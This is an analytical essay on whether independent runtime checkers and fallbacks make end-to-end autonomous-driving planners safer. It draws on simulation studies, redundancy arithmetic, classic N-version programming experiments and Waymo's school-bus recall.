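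Tesla's system is also end-to-end and uses only cameras. Neither Axios nor Shirouzu mentions a separate checker in Tesla's cars, but their reports are short, so this is weak evidence that none exists. Using only cameras would limit what a checker could do. In a car with radar, a checker can directly measure the distance and speed of a solid object, even if no camera-based software has recognised it. In a camera-only car, any checker has to work from the same kind of images as the planner.

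NVIDIA offers developers something closer to the traditional arrangement. Its Alpamayo models reason in text about the road and plan the next steps, and developers can combine them with Halos, a safety system for vehicles. NVIDIA describes part of Halos as guardrails made of "deterministic, rule-based functions", so the same input always produces the same output. The functions include automatic emergency braking, collision warning, blind spot monitoring and lane departure warning. Several of these come from driver assistance and alert a person, which is of little use in a car without a driver. Emergency braking acts by itself, but it usually responds to an imminent collision and doesn't review the whole trajectory. The guardrail layer also includes "world model perception", so it may have its own description of the scene and not need to rely on Alpamayo's text. NVIDIA doesn't specify which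 sensors or models supply that description.

Waymo says a model without such protection isn't good enough. Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried the same tools as its rivals, and that purely end-to-end models fell short of its safety bar at the scale of its service. Waymo has driven more miles without a human driver than almost anyone, so its experience deserves some weight. However, it didn't publish the comparison, the size of the shortfall or the safety bar. Axios points out that Waymo also benefits if regulators adopt standards that favour a company with years of testing. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop, but he would not call either approach safer than the other.

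The claim is also limited to "pure" end-to-end systems, so it would not apply to a rival that adds a checker with its own perception. Published experiments on such additions are small and run in simulators, but they include numbers, unlike the companies' statements.

### A guard that reads the model's outputs

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks a finished driving model's commands just before they reach the throttle, brake and steering. The team used TransFuser v6, a leading research model that combines cameras, lidar and radar, and did not retrain it. The guard reads four things the model makes available as it drives: a list of detected objects, an overhead map of the scene, radar returns with distances and speeds, and the points the model plans to drive through.

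Five rules turn this information into limits on the command, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. If the command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the closest command that satisfies all of them. For obstacles, the guard uses a stopping-distance formula based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and considers only objects within a corridor around the planned path, so that it doesn't brake for every parked car. Two channels detect these objects. One uses the camera detections, and the other responds to anything solid on radar without classifying it. In one test, the model accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard braked because the radar channel detected the wall.

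The main test used Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other uses unfamiliar ones. The team ran each route three times. With the guard, the share of unfamiliar routes completed without a failure rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. Over 300 runs, that is roughly 19 pedestrian collisions falling to 9 and 14 vehicle collisions falling to 10, so the drop in vehicle collisions could easily be chance. The scores for the unguarded model came from a public leaderboard, while the team ran the guarded version itself, so some of the difference may reflect how the runs were carried out.

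The guard lowered the success rate where the model already drove well. On the familiar routes, the rate fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark whose scenarios the model knows well, it fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so failures became about five times as common. Many of the added failures were probably due to delays, since the guard can only slow the car down and timeouts rose on Fail2Drive. A commercial robotaxi's planner presumably spends most of its time in situations it handles well, so false interventions may matter as much to a fleet as the collisions prevented.

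Patiño Idarraga and colleagues say that the guard can be attached to any end-to-end model that exposes its scene signals. For models that don't, they suggest adding "heads", small networks that translate the model's embeddings into readable objects without changing how it drives. A head would give a trajectory-only model an object list, but it can only recover what the embeddings contain. If the model has learned to discard distant cyclists because they rarely affected its trajectory, the head will not find them. The planner would also never use the head's output, so even an accurate list might not be faithful to what the planner used.

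The guard therefore relies on the model's description of the scene, and the team says the safety guarantee holds only if that description is correct. The guard also relies on the model's planned path. When that path steers round an obstacle, the guard narrows its corridor to allow the manoeuvre. This keeps the car from getting stuck behind parked vans, but it means the planner's output partly determines how strictly the guard checks it.

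### A checker that builds its own description

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses its own perception software, BEVFormer, instead of relying on the driving model to detect what is on the road. BEVFormer turns images from several cameras into an overhead view of vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles and stop signals. The checker mainly needs the driving model's trajectory, so it could work with a model that outputs nothing else.

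Argus predicts where the car and everything around it will be over the next three seconds. It draws a box around each vehicle and pedestrian, enlarges the boxes to allow for error, and looks for overlaps between the car's box and any other. It also looks for missed stop signals and for a car that has stalled where it shouldn't. If enough recent checks find a danger, a rule-based planner takes over, steers around fixed obstacles and sets a speed that keeps the car clear of whatever is ahead. The driving model regains control after several checks in a row find no danger.

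The team tested Argus in CARLA with three end-to-end models, UniAD, VAD and TCP. They ran each combination twice over, once with BEVFormer's view of the scene and once with the true scene taken directly from the simulator. The second version shows what a checker with perfect sight could do. These are the results on 220 routes from Bench2Drive, averaged over five repetitions:

| Measure | Driving model | Model alone | Argus with cameras | Argus with the true scene |
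| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions per kilometre | TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Collisions per kilometre | UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| Collisions per kilometre | VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |
| Routes completed without a violation | TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% |
| Routes completed without a violation | UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
| Routes completed without a violation | VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% |

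Argus roughly halved the collisions using cameras alone, and giving it the true positions of everything around the car helped surprisingly little more. With those positions, the car with UniAD still hit something about four times per kilometre. The remaining collisions must come from other weaknesses, such as crude predictions of how people will move or a fallback that starts too late.

Accurate perception made more difference in other tasks. Argus prevented all failures to obey stop signals when given the true scene, but only about half on average when it relied on cameras. In scenarios that required overtaking, UniAD's success rate rose from 13% to 22% when Argus used cameras and to 51% when Argus had the true scene.

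The team also measured how often Argus took over at the right time, counting a takeover as necessary if it came in the three seconds before a violation. Using cameras, Argus missed 5.8% of the violations, and 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. When given the true scene instead, it missed 3.0%, and 31% of its takeovers were unnecessary. Better perception would therefore nearly halve the misses but leave most of the unnecessary takeovers.

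The checker took about 365 milliseconds to assess each frame when it used BEVFormer for perception, but only about 4 milliseconds when the simulator supplied the scene. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels about 3.7 metres in 365 milliseconds. The checker could still run alongside UniAD, which was even slower, and faster hardware would help. But nearly all of the checker's computation took place in a neural network that is hard to verify, and Wang and colleagues assume accurate perception in their formal argument that Argus keeps the car safe.

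The small gap between camera and perfect sight may also not carry over well to a robotaxi. The three models in the experiment crashed so often that many of their mistakes were probably obvious, like driving through an intersection in front of a large emergency vehicle, and a checker can catch those with only a rough view of the scene. A planner good enough for commercial service would make fewer obvious mistakes, and more of the remaining ones might involve people the checker's cameras would also struggle to detect, such as a cyclist in low sun or a pedestrian half hidden by a van.

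## Whether the checker fails together with the planner

If low sun hides a cyclist from the planner's cameras, it may well hide her from the checker's cameras too, and the checker will accept a trajectory that runs into her. The second premise of the fallback argument is that this rarely happens, because the checker does not share the planner's failures. The third premise is that the checker is simple enough to verify. These two premises are hard to satisfy together, because giving the checker its own perception software makes it more independent but harder to verify.

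### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye has a rule, called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, for combining three systems. The Primary proposes, for example, a trajectory or an estimate of where the lane runs. The Guardian, a checker, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the Guardian accepts, the car follows the Primary. Otherwise it follows the Fallback, which makes its own proposal.

The rule extends the two-out-of-three vote. Mobileye gives the example of a car deciding whether to brake, with a camera as Primary, radar as Guardian and lidar as Fallback. The car follows the camera if the radar agrees with it, and otherwise follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them. When there are more than two possible answers, a vote may produce no majority, since three systems may estimate three different lane shapes. But a Guardian can still test whether a given estimate is acceptable.

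*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, states a theorem about this rule. If the parts fail independently, each with probability at most ε, the whole system fails with probability of order ε². The presentation omits the proof, which is short.

The Primary or the Fallback fails when its proposal is dangerous. The Guardian fails when it accepts a dangerous proposal or rejects a safe one. No single failure causes harm. If only the Primary fails, the Guardian rejects its proposal and the car follows a safe Fallback. If only the Guardian fails, it rejects a safe proposal, but the Fallback is also safe. If only the Fallback fails, the car doesn't use it. A dangerous result therefore needs at least two failures:

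- The Primary and the Guardian fail, so the car follows a dangerous trajectory that the Guardian accepted.
- The Primary and the Fallback fail, so the Guardian correctly rejects one dangerous trajectory and the car follows another.
- The Guardian and the Fallback fail, so the Guardian rejects a safe trajectory and the car follows a dangerous one.

Because the failures are independent, the two parts in any given pair both fail with probability at most ε², and this happens in at least one of the three pairs with probability at most 3ε². (If each part fails with probability exactly ε, the probability is 3ε² − 2ε³, because 3ε² triple-counts the case where all three parts fail.) If each part fails in 1 in 10,000 situations, the bound is 3 in 100 million. Engineers would only have to build and test parts that are thousands of times less reliable than the whole.

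The theorem assumes the same low rate for the Guardian's false interventions as for its missed dangers, which is optimistic. SafetyNet's fallback layer was in control for about 8% of the driving time, and over a third of Argus's takeovers were unnecessary. Suppose the Guardian wrongly rejects 1 in 100 safe trajectories, and everything else fails 1 time in 10,000. The probability of the third pair alone is then about one in a million, 33 times the whole bound. False interventions therefore reduce safety as well as comfort, because each one makes the car depend on the Fallback.

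### When one failure in a hundred has a common cause

Suppose that 1% of each part's failures have a common cause that defeats all three parts at once. Each part still fails in 1 in 10,000 situations, so the common cause defeats all three in 1 in a million. The remaining failures are independent, as before, and add slightly less than 3 in 100 million. The total is about 1.03 in a million, or about 34 times the original bound.

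If *s* is the share of failures with a common cause, the probability that the system fails is approximately

$$s\varepsilon + 3(1-s)^2\varepsilon^2$$

With ε at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | System failures per million situations | Compared with full independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 4 times |
| 1% | 1.03 | 34 times |
| 5% | 5.03 | 168 times |
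| 20% | 20.02 | 667 times |

Redundancy still helps in every row, but when 20% of failures have a common cause, three systems together are only five times as reliable as one. Building better parts also helps less than the theorem suggests, because making each part ten times more reliable shrinks the independent term a hundredfold but the common-cause term only tenfold.

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye allowed for some of this with a bound of 3*cp*² for three subsystems, where *p* is the failure probability of each and *c* measures how much more often two of them fail together than independence predicts. In the 1% example, *c* is about 100. If engineers made each subsystem ten times better and the common-cause share stayed at 1%, *c* would rise to about 1,000, and the combined failure probability would no longer be "of order ε²" in any useful sense.

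Nobody seems to know what share of a robotaxi's failures come from common causes. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models four designs for a Level 4 motorway car, three of them with a checker and a fallback. It assumes that common causes account for 5% to 20% of failures in complex components, and describes its parameter values as preliminary estimates guided by an industry working group. If those shares are realistic, the 1% in the example is too low.

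They also found that varying the share barely changed how often the car ended up in an unsafe state in the long run, which seems to count against the arithmetic above. The effect was probably small because the car in their model can become unsafe in many other ways. Its components never recover after failing, and its last-resort emergency stop fails 5% to 25% of the time. Common causes matter most when everything else is very reliable, as it would have to be in a large robotaxi fleet.

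### Twenty-seven programs

The obvious way to avoid common causes of failure is to have separate teams build the planner and the checker. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether that works. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers ran a million random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million.

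Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. In two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. The shared faults the researchers analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they didn't simply reflect one teacher's habits.

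The experiment used one small task, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that writing several versions is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The tenfold figure shouldn't be applied to cars, but the experiment is good evidence that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures.

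Two systems can also fail together because some situations are hard for both, even if they share no mistake. Suppose 1 in 100 situations involves low sun. In those situations, the planner and the checker each miss a cyclist 1% of the time, independently, and they never miss one otherwise. Each then fails in 1 in 10,000 situations overall, and multiplying the two rates predicts a joint failure in 1 in 100 million. The true rate is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in a million. Multiplying the overall rates therefore understates the risk by a factor of 100, even if the checker has its own cameras, code and training data.

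Such an error is easy to miss in testing. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when failure rates are very low. In the 1% example, a developer who tested the whole system in a million situations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no failure.

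This affects one of Mobileye's main selling points. On its *True Redundancy* page, the company claims that each of its two perception channels needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses its sensors first. The reduction comes from testing each channel separately and multiplying the results, which assumes that the channels fail independently, so it can't be evidence that they do. To look for shared failures, engineers can replay every known failure of one channel through the other and count how many it also misses. This is easier than waiting for both to fail on the road, but it only covers failures that engineers have found.

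### What an end-to-end planner and its checker may share

Two neural networks from the same company may have much more in common than Knight and Leveson's students, who had varied backgrounds. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that programmers are trying multiple versions again because language models have made them cheap to write. But if one model writes every version, they all have the same author, which raises a concern similar to the one about learned planners and checkers.

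Sensors are the most obvious common cause of failure, since dirt on a lens can hide a cyclist from every network that uses that camera. The encoder, which turns sensor data into embeddings, is another. If the checker reads an object list that depends on the planner's encoder, a cyclist lost in the encoder is missing from the input to both the planner and the checker. Giving the checker its own encoder solves this problem, but if both encoders were trained on the same recordings, and those contain few cargo bikes, both may misjudge a cargo bike. Two student networks trained from the same teacher network can also reproduce its mistakes, even if their internal designs differ.

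Mobileye separates the channels at the sensors. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own description of the scene, and the company ran separate test fleets to make sure each could drive alone. Shashua compared this to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time. Separating the sensors probably reduces the chance that a single cause, such as glare, makes both channels fail, but heavy rain or a half-hidden pedestrian could still cause problems for both.

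BMW already sells cars with a system that uses a related idea, Personal Pilot L3. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the system calculates separate safety constraints from individual sensor channels and switches to a fallback trajectory if the car violates two or more of them. A fault in one channel therefore can't trigger the switch by itself. But the system is Level 3, so it can prompt a human driver to take over, which a robotaxi cannot do.

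Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue that end-to-end training can waste the redundancy of having several kinds of sensor. Their toy problem has three sensors, each of which is wrong with probability ε. Two of them, standing for radar and lidar, are easy to learn from, and the third, standing for the camera, is hard. A network that learns only the easy two has to guess when they disagree, which happens in a fraction of about 2ε of cases. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the error is about ε. Learning the third sensor would reduce the error to order ε², but it helps only in the rare cases where the other two disagree. Joint training therefore provides very little signal for learning it, and the error stays near ε for a long time. If each sensor has its own network, the camera network learns from every example.

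The mechanism is plausible, but the problem has only a few variables, each either +1 or −1, and Mobileye sells the alternative. Mobileye's own system may also have a common cause of failure. The presentation shows one large teacher network training many student networks for different products, but Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz don't say whether a Primary and its Guardian would learn from the same teacher.

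Waymo's published design has two places where a common cause could make the planner and checker fail together. One is the World Decoder, which supplies both trajectories and validation signals. A validation layer that relied mainly on those signals would probably share the encoders' blind spots, but this is an inference, since Waymo hasn't disclosed what else the layer uses.

The other is the foundation model behind all of Waymo's teachers. This suggests that a blind spot in that model could affect the car, the simulated traffic around it and the software that scores its driving. For example, the car might misjudge cargo bikes, and the simulator might contain too few realistic ones to expose the problem. Waymo could guard against this with real recordings, human reviewers or separately trained models. It calls the validation layer independent but hasn't explained in what sense.

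### A checker that might be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) makes the best case for combining a complicated system with a simple one, and that case doesn't require independent failures in the usual sense. Littlewood had been involved in assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The other was hard-wired and far simpler, and engineers might plausibly argue that it had no design faults.

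Littlewood and Rushby call the simple channel "possibly perfect". Perfect here means that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Suppose the complex channel fails on a given occasion with probability $p_A$, and the probability that the simple channel is imperfect is $q_B$. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times q_B$$

The second number is the probability that the simple channel has any fault at all, not how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that if the simple channel has a fault, it fails every time the complex one does. The system can then fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one has a fault. These events are independent once their probabilities are known, because a fault in the simple channel doesn't make the complex channel any more likely to fail on a given occasion. Hard situations no longer prevent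 multiplying the two probabilities, because a fault-free channel works in hard and easy situations alike.

They add a separate term for causes common to both channels, such as a mistaken safety requirement. In their example, that term is 1 in 100,000, the complex channel fails 1 time in 1,000, and the simple channel has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the last two figures gives another 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from common causes.

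For a complex system with a monitor, which is closer to a planner with a checker, the rate of undetected failures is at most

$$M + F_A \times q_B$$

where $F_A$ is the complex system's failure rate and $M$ is the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as sensors. Suppose a planner outputs a dangerous trajectory once every 10,000 hours, and a fifth of these come from perception errors that the checker shares. Even if the checker's rules have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, dangerous trajectories will get through about once every 50,000 hours. Nearly all of them come from $M$, so further work on verifying the rules would achieve almost nothing.

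Giving the checker its own perception reduces $M$, but the perception software then becomes part of the channel that has to be possibly perfect. Littlewood and Rushby hold that if testing reveals even one failure, engineers can no longer claim the channel may be perfect and have to replace it. Argus, the camera-based checker that roughly halved collisions in simulation, missed 5.8% of violations. Its probability of being imperfect is therefore 1, and its developers can't use the formula to claim any safety benefit from it. To count the collisions it prevented, they would have to show how far its failures overlap with the planner's, which is the difficult problem that the formula avoids.

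Later work relaxes the requirement a little. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a perception network with a measurable miss rate is far from quasi-perfect. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) lets assessors who are unsure of the two probabilities multiply the claims and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure of the same for $q_B$, they can be 85% sure that the system fails less than 1 time in 100 million. This rule accounts for uncertainty about a checker but doesn't help when the checker is known to be imperfect.

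Drago and colleagues' model reflects the same difficulty. In all three of its designs with a checker, it treats the checker as a complex component subject to common-cause failures. It treats only the small selectors that choose which commands to pass on as simple and fully verifiable. So the switch and the final comparison of distances may be the only parts of a robotaxi that engineers can hope to prove correct, and most of the checker's work happens before that comparison.

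Littlewood and Rushby also describe two aviation incidents in which a monitor didn't help. In one, in 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty. A fault kept the fuel computers' commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system passed on its alarm only if both fuel computers had failed, and it wrongly judged that they had not. The monitor's alarm therefore depended on the status of the system it was monitoring.

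In 1997, the instrument displays of an American Airlines A300 went blank while its pilots were struggling to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor had treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as bad data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so proving its software correct would not have prevented the incident.

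### The case for a learned checker

That incident also suggests why a developer might want a learned checker despite these problems. A rule covers only dangers that somebody has written down, so even a perfectly verified rule can miss the same danger every time. Suppose a ball rolls into the road from between two parked cars. A collision rule would test the trajectory against the ball and might find that the car will miss it. A checker trained on thousands of recordings could have learned that a child sometimes follows a ball, and it could reject a trajectory that keeps the car's speed up. Its failures would still be difficult to bound.

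In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) propose using both kinds of checker. They studied how well standard safety analysis methods apply to end-to-end driving. One method lists and scores the ways each component can fail. Another, fault tree analysis, traces which combinations of failures lead to an accident. Both assume that components have clear boundaries and that failures have traceable causes. An end-to-end model would normally appear in a fault tree as a single box, so engineers would learn very little from the tree about how the model might fail.

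Pitale and colleagues therefore divided a reference model, assembled from two published designs, into parts such as its encoder, its training data and its trajectory planner. They scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three scores. One of the highest results, 252 (9 × 7 × 4), was for imaginary obstacles that appear when engineers run the network at reduced numerical precision to save computing power. Outdated training data that lacks new kinds of road user, such as e-scooters, scored 216.

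The proposed design adds a learned "policy monitor", which checks for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions and tests whether the trajectory matches the command. A "safety evaluator" checks the trajectory against rules and the laws of physics. The car follows a trajectory only if it passes both. With the proposed safeguards, the score for imaginary obstacles falls from 252 to 63, because the rating for difficulty of detection falls from 4 to 1.

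These scores are expert judgements, and the team didn't test whether the monitor detects anything. They gave all eight failures on their list the best possible detection score after mitigation, which looks optimistic. They also count it as progress that some accidents now require two failures instead of one. It is, but by the arithmetic above, the progress may be very small if the planner and the monitor learned from the same data.

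The way the design combines its checks is more persuasive, because a trajectory must pass both the rules and the learned monitor. The monitor can reject a trajectory that the rules accept but can't approve one that they reject, so adding it can't let more dangerous trajectories through. It does cause more false interventions, each of which sends the car to its fallback. A developer could then claim verification for the rules and report measured results for the monitor, keeping the two kinds of evidence separate. If a learned checker could overrule the rules, a proof about the rules would establish little about how the car behaves.

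Another option is to build safety tests into the planner itself. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) does this with DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model that uses cameras and lidar. Training penalises trajectories that leave the drivable area, come too close to other road users or change acceleration abruptly. When the trained model drives, it generates variations on its preferred trajectory, with small changes in heading, speed and sideways position, and adds its second and third choices. It then scores all of these using a map and its own forecasts of where other road users will go, and picks the safest.

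The team tested this on 12,146 recorded scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that gives a score of zero for serious failures such as hitting a pedestrian or driving onto the pavement. Zero scores fell from 653 to 340, and cases where the car left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154. However, the collision-avoidance score barely changed, rising from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100.

This is roughly what we would expect if the checker's independence from the planner matters. The map is separate from the model, so it can expose a planner's mistake about where the road is. The forecasts come from an extra layer on the same model, so if the model has misjudged a pedestrian, the forecast may well be wrong too. The comparison is confounded, though, because the training penalties also changed the planner and there were more drivable-area failures to remove. The team also assumed that the car knows its position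 on the map to within a fraction of a lane.

Training a planner on the same tests that later check it can make the planner safer without reducing the number of dangerous trajectories that reach the road. Suppose a planner outputs 1,000 dangerous trajectories over some distance, and the checker catches 990. Engineers then train the planner on the checker's verdicts until it no longer produces those 990. The remaining ten are the ones the checker can't catch, so ten still reach the road, even though the planner by itself is 100 times safer.

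Real training would probably remove some of the other ten as well. But a safety case that multiplied the new planner's failure rate by the checker's old miss rate would predict one dangerous trajectory in ten times the distance, when there could be up to ten in the original distance. Under the original Simplex argument, engineers could retrain the planner as often as they liked and keep the same proof, provided the checker caught everything. The share an imperfect checker catches depends on the planner's mistakes, so engineers have to measure it again each time they retrain.

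## Whether the rules cover the danger and the fallback is safer

The fourth premise of the fallback argument is that the checker's rules cover the dangers that matter, and the fifth is that a safer alternative is available in time. Even a checker that has perfect perception and shares no faults with the planner will accept a dangerous trajectory if none of its rules forbids it, and rejecting a trajectory only helps if the car has something safer to do.

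### Passing a stopped school bus

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped. Suppose a robotaxi stops, detects nobody in its path and pulls slowly past the bus. The car can easily follow this trajectory and hits nothing, so the maneuver would pass the feasibility and collision tests in SafetyNet, the fallback layer that Vitelli and colleagues tried in San Francisco. It is still dangerous, because a child hidden from the sensors may run out from in front of the bus. The law protects that child, but a collision test only protects people the car has detected or predicted.

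Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses from September 2025. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a car with no safety operator on board drove round a bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were stopping, or starting to stop, for school buses and then driving on too soon. The cars had a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After an August software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

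The cars had one rule to stay stopped for school buses and another to keep out of the way, and the two could conflict. A change in the prediction software made the cars follow the wrong one. Waymo's fix gave priority to staying stopped. Anyone writing a checker would have needed to get the same priority right, because a list of individually sensible rules doesn't determine which one comes first.

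Waymo reported no collisions and said the sensors its cars use to detect and avoid people "remained fully functional" as the cars passed the buses. That makes the behaviour less dangerous, but it also means that a collision test could have worked perfectly and still accepted every one of these trajectories.

A legality test should have rejected the trajectories that passed stopped school buses. Waymo says its validation layer tests trajectories against traffic law, and Waymo (2026) calls the layer "non-negotiable" for expanding a Level 4 service safely. But the company didn't mention the layer in its recall filing, and the public record doesn't show what the layer did. It may have had no rule for school buses, or its rule may have used the same mistaken prediction. It may also have rejected some of the trajectories, and the fallback may then have passed the bus anyway. We also don't know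 how often the layer kept a car stopped when the planner proposed going, since nobody would have reported those cases.

### After the fix

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a bus that was picking up students in Austin, Texas. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no crash.

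A better rule about school buses would not have helped if the checker took the remote worker's answer as fact. The checker would have needed its own detection of the stop arms, and engineers would have had to let it overrule a person. Letting it do so is awkward, because remote workers exist largely because software sometimes misreads a scene.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

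Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but this doesn't show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and much more time has passed since, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if they had become rarer. Comparing incident rates before and after the fix would settle this, but NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

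Austin's school district, which had documented 19 incidents, asked Waymo to take a simpler precaution and stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, then asked in 2025 whether the company had done so or planned to. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo has declined.

Stopping for school buses is a well-known duty, yet Waymo, despite its experience, got it wrong in a routine software release. It would therefore be optimistic to assume that a checker's rules cover the unusual cases.

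### Planning faults that collision checks don't detect

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a car that avoids collisions also drives correctly. Their simulated car's mission was to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach a goal before its fuel budget ran out. They then inserted faults into the planner's high-level commands, so that the car might skip a checkpoint or head into a restricted area while driving smoothly and hitting nothing.

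They ran each of six set-ups 108 times. Five of them are the most useful to compare:

| Checker | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-area violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex with driving-safety rules | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Driving-safety rules applied to predicted future states | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules applied to the current state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
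| Driving-safety and mission rules applied to predicted future states | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The zeros in the second and third rows are expected, because those checkers had no rules about checkpoints or restricted areas. These zeros illustrate the fourth premise, since no improvement to a collision test would have changed them. Skipping a checkpoint isn't dangerous in itself, but entering a restricted area could be, for example if it were a street closed for a fire.

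The checker in the fourth row had the right rules and detected 41% of the faults, but the car completed no more missions than it did without a checker. By the time a rule was broken, it was often too late to recover. With the best checker, the car completed 52% of its missions when the checker predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four. But prediction also led the checker to reject between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands on runs without an inserted fault, depending on how far ahead it looked.

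Even with the best checker, 30 missions failed, all of them after the fallback took over. The fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which often didn't work in dense traffic. Of the 30 failures, 24 involved a breach of the driving-safety limits, and late or missing detection contributed to only nine. The simulation was simple, but most of its remaining failures occurred because the fifth premise didn't hold, rather than the fourth.

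### When braking is the more dangerous choice

Most proposed fallbacks brake. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres per second when its checker detects a pedestrian who isn't there, and the fallback brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A human driver 15 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

The robotaxi stops in about 14 metres, which leaves the driver behind about 29 metres before she hits it. She travels 22.5 metres before braking and hits the robotaxi at about 12 metres per second (44 kilometres per hour). If the robotaxi had instead slowed at 2 metres per second squared, the gap would never have fallen below 11 metres. Under RSS, Mobileye's rules for safe distances, the driver behind would be to blame for following too closely, which is reasonable as a rule about fault but doesn't make the robotaxi's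 passengers any safer.

Stopping can be dangerous even if nobody is close behind. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) points out that a car is generally not safe when stopped in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing. A simple fallback has to be acceptable everywhere the car drives, so each new kind of road can invalidate it even if the planner stays the same.

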